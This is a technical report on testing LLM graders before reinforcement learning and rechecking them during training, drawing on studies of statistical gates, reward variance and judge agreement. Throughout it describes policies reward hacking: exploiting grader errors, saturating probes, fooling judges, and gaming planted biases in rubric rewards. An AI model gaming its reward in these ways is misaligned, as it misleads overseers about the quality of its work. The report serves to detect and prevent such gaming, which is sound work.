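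A grader can also pass overall while disagreeing with one group of raters. Four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters for a set of conversations labelled for safety. When they tested 13 demographic groups of raters separately, only one of the four passed in every group, and the other three failed in the Latinx group. These groups divide the raters rather than the outputs, so a team would need to run this check as well as testing its strata.

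Both tests were designed to choose annotators, and neither separates false positives from false negatives. A policy can learn to exploit an error even if doctors make it as often as the grader does. The medical team could therefore add a relative test to its gate, but it should keep the fixed limit on false positives.

### The decision in the worked example

The team has written into its gate that it will use exact bounds for both conditions. The results are:

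| Stratum | Agreement, lower bound | False-positive rate, upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | at least 85% | at most 30% | |
| A: short factual answers | 91.7% | 61% | Undecided |
| B: long multi-part answers | 85.8% | 29.5% | Pass |
| C: refusals and hedged answers | 88.1% | 12% | Pass |
| D: outputs of the pilot run | 72.6% | 62% | Fail |

Training may not start, because the gate requires every stratum to pass.

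A and D both miss the limit on false positives, but for different reasons. In D, the lower bound on the false-positive rate is 43%, which is above the 30% limit. The upper bound on agreement, 82.7%, is also below its threshold. In A, human labellers failed only 16 answers, and the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 61%, so the data can't show whether the grader meets the limit.

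A should not be let through just because bad answers there are rare. Even if the grader passed 61% of them, they would receive only about 5% of the rewards in that stratum at the start. But if those false positives have a common cause, the policy can learn to produce more of them, and their share of the rewards would grow.

Stratum B passed narrowly. One more false positive among its 70 bad answers would have raised the upper bound to about 31%. The team should still accept the result, since it would have had to accept a failure if the stratum had narrowly missed.

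The illustrative gate sets no limit on false negatives, but a real one should. In C, the exact upper bound on the false-negative rate is 19%. With a limit of 15%, C would be undecided too, and the team would have to find out whether the grader penalizes justified caution.

### What to do when a stratum does not pass

Stratum A needs more labels. If the grader's true false-positive rate there is 20%, the team needs about 119 bad answers for an 80% chance of meeting the limit. At 8 bad answers per 100, that means labelling about 1,500 answers, which would take two raters roughly 250 hours in total at five minutes per answer each. If the true rate is 37.5%, as observed, the new labels will only confirm that the grader fails. A first step that takes less work is to have a specialist recheck the existing labels blind, since a few mistakes could account for much of the observed rate. The team should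 also decide beforehand whether to add new labels to the first 200, because testing a growing sample repeatedly makes a false pass more likely.

More labels won't help in D, where the problem is the grader itself. The team should read the 42 false positives, look for what they have in common and repair the grader. The repaired grader needs a new pilot run and fresh labels in every stratum, not just D, because stricter instructions that catch D's bad answers might also make the grader reject more of C's hedged ones.

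The team can exclude a stratum from training if it is defined by its prompts. For instance, if the grader failed only on questions about children's doses, the team could remove those questions from training. The team can't exclude D this way, because D consists of outputs the policy learned to write in response to ordinary prompts. Removing the pilot's outputs from the test would not fix the grader's weakness.

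The last option is to escalate doubtful outputs to a stronger grader or a person. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) describe a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. A judge gives a confidence with each verdict, and the verdict counts only if the confidence reaches a cutoff. They start with a very strict cutoff and compute an exact upper bound on how often the verdicts that reach it disagree with human labels. They then lower the cutoff step by step and stop before the bound exceeds the target. Because the order is fixed in advance, they need no correction for trying many cutoffs.

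Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries. They used 500 human-labelled pairs to choose cutoffs and set a target of 90% agreement. A sequence of three judges, each stronger than the one before, met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When they chose a cutoff for the strongest judge from the observed disagreement rate instead of its upper bound, only 47.5% of the splits met the target. This is good evidence for basing decisions on bounds.

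The method is harder to use in training. The three judges together gave verdicts on only 55.7% of the pairs, and a training run needs a way to handle the rest. Sending them all to people would take too long. Judging even 5% of the 76,800 rollouts in a small run would take one rater 320 hours at five minutes each. The guarantee also applies only to outputs like those used to choose the cutoff, and a policy may learn to write bad answers that make the grader confident.

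### False approvals and false refusals

Requiring every stratum to pass needs no correction for multiple tests, because it doesn't increase the risk of approving a bad grader. Suppose the grader is inadequate in one stratum and good in the others. It can be approved only if it passes in the inadequate stratum, which happens at most 5% of the time with a 95% bound. Additional strata can only make approval less likely. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The same reasoning applies to several conditions within a stratum, such as agreement and the false-positive rate.

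The drawback is that good graders often fail. The table shows a grader's chance of meeting the 85% agreement threshold in a single stratum, called the power of the test, and how many labels it would take to raise that chance to 80%.

| True agreement | Chance of passing with 200 labels | Labels for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 30% | 823 |
| 90% | 65% | 282 |
| 92% | 92% | 136 |
| 95% | over 99% | 59 |

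Showing that a grader is better than the threshold takes hundreds of labels if the margin is small. The limit on false positives can be even harder to meet. If the grader's true false positive rate in stratum B is 20%, it has only about a 57% chance of meeting the 30% limit when tested on 70 bad answers.

These chances multiply across strata. With five strata and 80% power in each, a good grader passes in all five only 33% of the time, because 0.8⁵ is 0.33. To raise that chance to 80%, the team needs about 96% power in each stratum. For a grader with 90% true agreement, this takes about 484 labels per stratum instead of 282. A team that can't collect that many labels should use fewer strata or build a better grader, rather than lower the thresholds after the test.

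Repeated attempts increase the risk of false approval. Testing five graders once each carries the same 23% risk as testing one inadequate grader five times, if each grader's true agreement is exactly 85% in one stratum and it is good everywhere else. The risk would be lower if the team tested all five on the same labels, because their results would be correlated.

The best protection is to compare the candidates on the tuning set and take only one of them to the gate. If the team wants to test all five, it can divide the 5% risk by five and use 99% bounds. This would raise the number of labels needed for 80% power at 90% true agreement from 282 to about 469. It would also reduce the lower bound on agreement in stratum B from 85.8% to about 84%, so B would fail. The team should also record every attempt, including graders it abandoned after seeing their results.

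### A gate from a study of deception

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, one of the few studies with an explicit gate, shows how much chance can affect a decision based on small samples. Before a judge could be used to decide whether customer-service agents had lied, it had to reach a kappa of 0.70 with human labels, with a false-positive rate of at most 15%, on both a development set and a held-out set of 30 items each. The paper defines the false-positive rate as the share of the judge's lie labels that people rejected, which differs from the definition used here.

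Two of the five candidates passed:

| Judge | Kappa, development | Kappa, held-out | Lie labels people rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 9.3% | Pass |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 2.4% | Pass |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.6% | Fail |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.0% | Fail |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 11.0% | Fail |

The study used GPT-5.1, which had the lowest kappa of the five on the held-out set. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed because of its result on the development set, although its kappa over all 60 items (0.811) was almost the same as GPT-5.1's (0.815). With only 30 items in each set, chance could easily have changed which judges passed.

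GPT-5.1's approximate lower bounds are 0.59 on the development set, 0.64 on the held-out set and 0.67 on both together, so it would fail if the bound had to reach 0.70. Claude Haiku 4.5 would pass on the held-out set (about 0.80) but not on the development set (about 0.66). Based on the reported rates, GPT-5.1 labelled only about 14 to 18 of the 60 items as lies each time it graded them. If people reject one or two of those labels, the upper bound on the rejected share is roughly 30%, twice the limit.

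The study used the judge mainly to evaluate models, and sensibly regraded stored dialogues with the other four candidate judges. All four preserved the study's main comparisons, such as more lying under explicit instructions than under incentives alone. This agreement is reassuring for an evaluation, but it does not show that the judge is safe to train against. The study did use the judge's lie labels as one training reward, but only to choose among stored dialogues, so the judge did not grade new outputs as the model changed.

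*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in models, reports its judges' kappa with human labels on a stratified set, with bootstrap intervals. It also reweights kappa to match the mix of responses in the full collection. A gate for starting training could use these figures directly, though this benchmark, too, used its judges for evaluation.

### When people agree only moderately: TASTE

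*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can judge AI safety research proposals, a task with no answer key. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model must choose the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that people would choose it 77% of the time.

A fixed threshold of 85% would make little sense here, because people would probably fail it. The model would also fail a relative threshold. If it was right on 55 of the 92 pairs, the exact one-sided bounds on its accuracy are about 51% and 68%. The model is probably better than guessing, but even at the upper bound it would be at least 8 points below the human estimate.

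The human figure is uncertain. For most comparisons, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not taken part in the discussion behind the benchmark's label, and the two scores in a pair could come from different people. A more common measure, which uses only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

The choice of pairs matters even more. The researchers' estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals and 68% afterward, counting only strong preferences. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and limited how often each proposal could appear. These choices make the benchmark's labels more reliable, but a grader in training would also have to compare proposals that people find hard to separate. A relative threshold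 taken from the clear cases would be too strict for those pairs, while one taken from all pairs might be too low to be useful.

A reader of the *TASTE* forum post objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If so, more resources might raise both figures.

A model can be strong at other tasks and still judge proposals poorly. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. With 92 pairs, a guessing model's score typically varies by about five percentage points by luck, so small differences between models mean little.

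Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs of proposals written for different prompts, with 69% accuracy. But GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question. A policy trained against such a grader might learn to write proposals that follow the question closely but are not worth pursuing.

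## How well agreement before training predicts the trained policy

The gate is based on the assumption that graders that agree with people train better policies. A few studies have tested this by training the same policy with different graders. Their results support using agreement to reject bad graders, but they give much less support for using it to choose among good ones.

### Where agreement predicts the result

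The clearest evidence comes from VerifyBench, a benchmark by Yan and colleagues for graders that compare an answer with a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that graders that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

Random errors probably don't explain the harm. If half the answers were good, an accuracy of 81% would mean a Youden's J of 0.62, and random errors at that level would only slow learning. It is more likely that the weaker graders made errors the policy could exploit, like those in the injected-error experiments. The two figures can't serve as thresholds for other graders, because accuracy depends on the mix of good and bad answers.

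In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) made a comparison closer to the worked example. They checked five graders against medical experts' verdicts on 940 rubric criteria, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with each grader. GPT-4.1 scored the trained policies on two medical benchmarks.

| Grader | Kappa with experts | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med |
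|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.58 | 45.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.74 | 48.9 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 0.80 | 56.6 | 65.8 |

The grader with the lowest kappa produced the weakest policy, although even that policy nearly doubled its HealthBench score. Kappa predicts little among the other four graders. Two graders with a kappa of 0.74 produced policies almost eight points apart, while the policy from the grader at 0.80 scored 0.2 points higher than the policy from the grader at 0.76. The correlation between kappa and the HealthBench score is 0.84 over all five graders, but only about 0.5 without the lowest-kappa grader.

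Some of these kappas are too close to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but if experts judged about half the criteria to be met, the standard error of each kappa would be roughly 0.02. It would be larger if a grader's errors clustered in particular answers. GPT-4.1 also scored the policies using the same instructions the graders followed in training, so the results would not reveal a fault in those instructions.

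In mathematics, too, a more accurate grader may improve the policy only slightly. Gupta and Joshi describe a trained grader, xVerify, that is far more accurate than the rule-based checker Math-Verify, but training with xVerify improved the policy by only 0.8 points more than training with Math-Verify. One likely reason is that the policy learned to put its final answer in the format Math-Verify recognizes, which would have removed many of that checker's false negatives.

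### When the more accurate grader trains the worse policy

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests several graders, most of them probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The researchers built probes on four sizes of Qwen3 model and fitted them to predict GPT-4o's verdict on each rubric criterion. They also tested an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. They used each grader to train Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions for 800 GRPO steps, then had GPT-4o score the trained model's answers to 100 new questions.

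The fixed-set score in the table is macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria an answer meets and those it doesn't.

| Grader | Fixed-set score | Policy score | 95% interval for policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
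| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B model, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The grader with the best fixed-set score trained the worst policy, and the one with the lowest score trained the second-best. The intervals for the 1.7B and 8B probes barely overlap, so the choice of test questions probably doesn't explain the gap between them, though it could explain most of the other gaps. Each grader had only one training run, and the intervals don't cover variation between runs.

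The suggested cause is saturation, where the grader gives nearly every answer the top reward. At step 800, the researchers looked at eight groups of four answers for each of three graders. The 8B probe scored every answer above 0.95, and the average standard deviation within a group was 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe and 0.102 for the written verdicts.

Saturation at step 800 may be a result of training rather than the cause of its poor result. The policy trained with the 8B probe improved from 0.232 to 0.506, so the rewards must have distinguished usefully between answers at some point. Later the policy may have learned to write whatever the probe rewards. One of its answers contained repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o gave it zero. Measuring the spread of rewards on the untrained policy's answers would help show which explanation is right.

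The fixed set is also a weak test of the probes because it contained no samples from the policy. Its answers were the dataset's reference answers and the most likely outputs of a related model. When the researchers added answers from two other model families, the 1.7B probe's score fell from 0.835 to 0.741. The four probes might rank differently on the policy's own answers.

GPT-4o also supplied the labels for fitting the probes, the labels in the fixed set and the final scores. On 99 answers, GPT-5 matched GPT-4o's verdicts with a macro-F1 of 0.853. The 8B probe therefore matched GPT-4o about as well as another strong model did, and its small lead over the 1.7B probe may reflect quirks in GPT-4o's labels more than better judgement. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, a human annotator preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe in 72 pairs and the untrained policy in 6. No human annotator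 compared policies trained with different graders.

### True/false verdicts and ratings

Zhang and colleagues compared training on a judge's ratings with training on its true/false verdicts. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, training on ratings usually produced better policies, even though the verdicts were more accurate. With the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ratings were more accurate than verdicts in three of four settings, but training on them produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

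Part of this mismatch may come from how the study measures accuracy. A true/false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating of 7 counts as 80% right if the reference models' average is 9, so the two accuracy figures are not on the same scale. Many differences between the policies are also small. On held-out medical questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.326 after training with GPT-OSS-20B's ratings and 0.321 with its true/false verdicts, with standard deviations between runs of 0.005 and 0.004. The same policy's gain on research questions, from 0.557 to 0.589, is more convincing.

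Zhang and colleagues think ratings help because they produce fewer ties. They measure the share of answer pairs in a group that receive the same reward, and the share of groups in which all the rewards are equal. A group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0 has 15 tied pairs out of 28, but GRPO can still learn from it because the rewards are not all equal.

Their other experiments suggest that training can survive many ties. When GPT-OSS-20B gave true/false verdicts without first writing a critique, tied pairs in Qwen3-1.7B's medical training rose from 34.8% to 69.4%, and groups with a single reward rose from 6.2% to 38.8%. The policy scored 0.323 on held-out medical questions, compared with 0.321 when the judge wrote critiques. When the weaker judge assessed all the criteria in one call instead of separately, single-reward groups in science training rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, and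 the score fell from 0.516 to 0.494. These tie rates come from the first 80 steps of one run per setting, so they may not describe the rest of training.

### A wide range of accuracy with similar results

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well a policy trained with it performs. For most questions in the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT separately with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO, and averaged each policy's scores on nine standard tests.

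Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. These policies were about as good as a model trained directly on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3, compared with 54.1 for the untrained policy.

This flat range covers only reward models that suited the policy. When Malik and colleagues used a reward model built on a different fine-tuned model, or one trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO, the policy did much worse, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. A team that picked the top reward model on the benchmark could get a poor policy.

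They also kept only the best checkpoint across several training configurations for each reward model. That shows what a reward model can achieve with careful tuning, but it could hide differences in how soon a policy starts to exploit the reward. A team that can't tell when to stop training might see larger gaps.

The benchmark was much better at predicting best-of-n selection. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers, the correlation between benchmark score and average performance was 0.87.

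### Why an accurate grader can teach slowly

To choose the best of 16 answers, a grader only has to rank them correctly. Training also depends on how far apart the rewards are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this by reward variance:

reward variance = average of (reward − mean reward)² over the policy's answers to a prompt

Suppose three answers deserve 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the grader gives them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. Every pair is in the right order, so the grader's ranking accuracy is 100%. But if each answer's influence on the update depends on how far its reward is from the mean, the update hardly changes the policy.

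Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

where the variance is an average over the training prompts, measured before training. If one grader's variance is an eighth of another's, its minimum time is twice as long. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the grader's. Low variance makes the gradient small, and it also limits how fast the gradient can grow, so training cannot quickly pick up speed.

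Two further theorems use a simplified policy in which every possible answer has its own adjustable parameter. The first shows that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate grader and quickly from an almost entirely inaccurate one. The second shows that which of two graders works better can depend on the starting policy, because a grader may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers but similar scores to another's. The theorems prove that such graders can exist but don't establish how common they are.

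To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with reward models that had been trained on different amounts of the policy's output. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth. They also made a flattened version of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but moved the rewards closer together.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
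|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of training prompts paired with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The flattened model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM itself.

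Reward model accuracy mattered more later in training. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy exploited their errors. The correlations from early in training are therefore a poor guide to a long run.

The correlation of −0.28 also makes agreement look less useful than the rest of the table does. The flattened model is artificial, and with so few reward models it has a large effect on the correlation. Among the five ordinary models, accuracy on the policy's own answers rises with reward variance, while accuracy on other answers mostly falls. Razin and colleagues found that training with reward models that were accurate only on other answers worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. This supports validating a grader on the policy's own rollouts.

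The theorem needs some care when applied to GRPO. Razin and colleagues mainly used a training method that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, though they report that their conclusions also hold in practice with GRPO. GRPO does divide by it, so it would give rewards of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 the same advantages as rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Shrinking all the differences between rewards by the same factor should therefore do little harm under GRPO. The greater dangers are exact ties and differences so small that they are mostly noise, which GRPO would magnify.

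### What to add to the gate

Low agreement is a good reason to reject a grader. The weakest graders did badly in VerifyBench and in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, and policies eventually exploit inaccurate reward models. Among graders that pass, a difference of a few points in agreement is a weak reason to prefer one over another. If two graders agree with people on 90% and 92% of outputs, the team should compare how the graders score groups of answers before choosing.

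The evidence for this comes mostly from models judging other models.

| Study | Reference for the grader | Reference for the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Medical experts | GPT-4.1 |
| *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three language models | GPT-OSS-120B, one of those three |
| Malik and colleagues | Mixed checks by programs, models and people | Nine standard tests |
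| Razin and colleagues | A reward model | The same reward model |

Only Zhou and colleagues compared each grader directly with human experts and then trained a policy with it. Only the study of probes gives confidence intervals for the graders' scores, and those scores measure agreement with GPT-4o. None of the five studies tests whether a lower bound on agreement with people predicts the quality of the trained policy.

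The first addition to the gate is a check on reward spread, which needs no human labels. The team samples eight answers to each of a few hundred training prompts, grades them all, and records the share of groups in which all eight answers get the same reward, the share of tied pairs, and the standard deviation of rewards within groups. If the grader can give different verdicts on the same answer, the team should grade the answers again. When two rewards for the same answer differ as much as rewards for two different answers, most of the spread is noise.

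In stratum A of the worked example, the grader passes 93% of answers. If every prompt had the same pass rate and the eight answers in a group were independent, all eight would pass in 56% of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups because their rewards would be identical. People pass 92% of the answers, so even a perfect grader would pass all eight in 51% of groups, and harder prompts would help more than a new grader. In stratum B, where the grader passes 69% of answers, all eight would get the same reward in only about 5% of groups. Real prompts differ in difficulty, which would raise all these shares.

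Spread should be a warning sign rather than another fixed threshold, since Zhang and colleagues' policies sometimes learned just as well with far more ties. Spread is also easy to increase without improving the grader. Adding a small random number to every reward would remove all the ties but teach the policy nothing useful. In a second experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model with the highest variance for every starting policy produced the largest gain in its own reward, but not in true reward, because it was too inaccurate. The supplementary set of 50 prompts with four labelled answers each can show whether the grader gives better answers higher rewards.

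The second addition is to score the pilot run with a reference other than the grader. The medical team already has the labels for this. Before training, the grader passes 76% of the policy's answers and people pass 74%, with strata A, B and C weighted by their shares. At the end of the pilot, the grader passes 80% and people pass 60%. If both sets of answers come from the same mix of prompts, the policy got worse while its reward rose. The human pass rate fell by 14 points, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

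People should judge at least some of the pilot's answers as a whole, without the rubric, because a grader can apply a poor rubric accurately. When Zhou and colleagues deleted half the criteria from each rubric and trained with ordinary rubric rewards, the policy's HealthBench score fell from 52.0 to 43.2. Checking verdicts on the remaining criteria would not have revealed the missing ones. In a medical experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a strong judge did not become less reliable at applying the rubric during training, yet judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

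A stronger language model can score more of the pilot's outputs than people can, but the policy may fool it too. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, policies trained with reasoning models as graders learned to fool the separate judge used to check them and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test.

Detecting a harmful grader takes fewer human-labelled pilot outputs than choosing between two good ones. The medical team could detect its 14-point fall with 200 labelled pilot outputs. If pilots with two different graders led to human pass rates of 70% and 75%, the team would need about 980 labelled outputs from each pilot for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

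## Checking the grader again while training runs

A grader is validated on the outputs that people labelled. Training then changes what the policy writes, so the validation goes out of date even if the grader stays the same. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published an early measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained policies against one reward model and scored them with another that stood in for people. The score from the first model kept rising, while the score from the second rose and then fell.

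*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of graders for robots, lists three ways to validate a grader: its agreement with human labels, the quality of the policy trained with it, and its behaviour when a policy tries to exploit it. The gate mostly tests agreement. Checks during training provide evidence on the other two.

### Two graders followed through training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured two graders' errors before training and tracked them until training ended. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both graders with a panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rather than with people.

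To track errors, they had the policy answer the same 300 test prompts every 25 steps. At each checkpoint they took the criteria that the grader credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint, and asked how many of these credits were wrong:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and the whole panel rejects the one worth 3. The exploitation rate is 3/6, or 50%.

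| Grader and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the weak grader initially gave credit wrongly on 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly denied credit on 6.8%. If the answers truly met about 30% of the criteria, its false-positive rate was about 15% and its Youden's J about 0.63. Random errors at that level would only have slowed learning.

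The trend in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level. Two answers to the same prompt differ by chance, so the grader would newly credit some criteria even if the policy had stopped learning, and many of those credits would be errors. The rate can also rise because real improvements run out. In either case, a higher rate means less of the new reward is for better answers. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

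Scores also rose and then fell on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong grader, the policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. The weak grader's reward kept rising almost to the end of training, so a team watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop at step 200.

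Larger policies also exploited the grader. With the weak grader in medicine, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

The kinds of error hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits into three groups of similar size: credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for something the answer merely implied, and for a related but different claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A team that read the false positives before training could therefore have found the main faults. But these groups are broad, and a new way of fooling the grader could fall within one of them without changing the proportions.

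They also propose a warning signal that needs no grader. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and they compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. This gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run), and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak in all four main runs. The signal takes little compute to add to human checks, but it doesn't measure whether the rubric is good.

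The model panel is the main weakness of the study. On a separate set of answers from older models, medical and science experts labelled about 3,200 criteria in each subject. The macro-F1 score against those experts was 79 to 81 for the panel models, about 80 for the strong grader and 75 to 76 for the weak one. The strong grader scored about as well as the panel models used to check it, so its low exploitation rate may partly reflect errors it shares with them. Each setting also had only one training run.

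### When the rubric is at fault

In the medical run with the strong grader, mentioned earlier, accurate grading still led to worse answers. Panel models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it.

Their ratings, from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
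|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more criteria but also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the rubric's weighting and these changes as a correlation, since they did not train with a rebalanced rubric.

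The 78.4% figure may overstate the harm. Judges working without a rubric were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favours the untrained model. On HealthBench questions, the judges preferred the untrained model in only 57% of the pairs where both methods produced a winner. Still, when people and the grader follow the same rubric, their agreement cannot show that the rubric is bad. Another rubric-based score may not show it either, since the policy's HealthBench score rose during the run in which judges without a rubric came to prefer the old answers. Some of the labels collected during training should therefore be verdicts on whole answers, as in the pilot.

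### How often to recheck

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the test of eight planted biases mentioned earlier in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with a judge that added a bonus for one feature, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself. They used two signals together to date the start of exploitation: a growing gap between the reward with and without the bonus, and a growing share of high-scoring answers with the feature.

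The policy began exploiting a bias sooner if the favored feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. Policies took 68 to 116 steps to exploit features that were about equally common in good and bad answers, but 460 and 478 steps to exploit self-praise, which was more common in bad answers. In five of the six runs where exploitation occurred, use of the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after it began.

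Checking every 50 steps would therefore usually catch a shortcut while it is spreading. The checks should continue to the end of the run, because stopping after a clean result at step 200 would have missed three of these six cases.

Comparing checkpoints makes a shortcut easier to see, because a friendly closing phrase looks harmless in a single answer. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late outputs, then narrows down when the change began. Its best version's estimate was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained a planted fault, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without one.

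### A recheck procedure

Suppose the medical team repairs its grader, passes the gate and starts a run of 500 steps, with a check every 50. Stratum D needs a new definition, because the pilot run is over and no new output can come from it. The team can define D by the features that the pilot's outputs shared, so that it can assign new rollouts to it. Each check then has six steps:

1. The policy answers the same 1,000 prompts as at the previous check, and the grader scores the answers.
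2. The team finds prompts where the grader failed the previous answer and passes the new one. People label 40 of these newly rewarded answers, chosen at random.
3. People label 15 random rollouts from each stratum of current training outputs, without seeing the grader's verdicts.
4. Someone compares outputs from this check with those from the start, looking for new formats, phrases or habits. Any that are spreading get their own stratum.
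5. The team compares the change in training reward with the change in an independent score, here the human pass rate.
6. The team applies its written stopping rules.

The team should label extra newly rewarded answers because they show what the policy is currently learning. To get a baseline for the error rate on these answers, the team can have the untrained policy answer the prompts twice and check the answers that go from fail to pass by chance. The random rollouts give an unbiased estimate of the policy's quality and can also reveal good answers that the grader now rejects. When pooling results across strata, the team should weight each stratum by its current share of the rollouts.

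This design uses 100 labels per check and 1,000 over the run. If two raters each spend five minutes per label, they would need about 167 hours in total. The 60 randomly sampled labels give the human pass rate a standard error of about 5 points. If training lowered that rate by 14 points, as it did in the pilot, one check would have about an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. It would usually miss a drop of 5 points.

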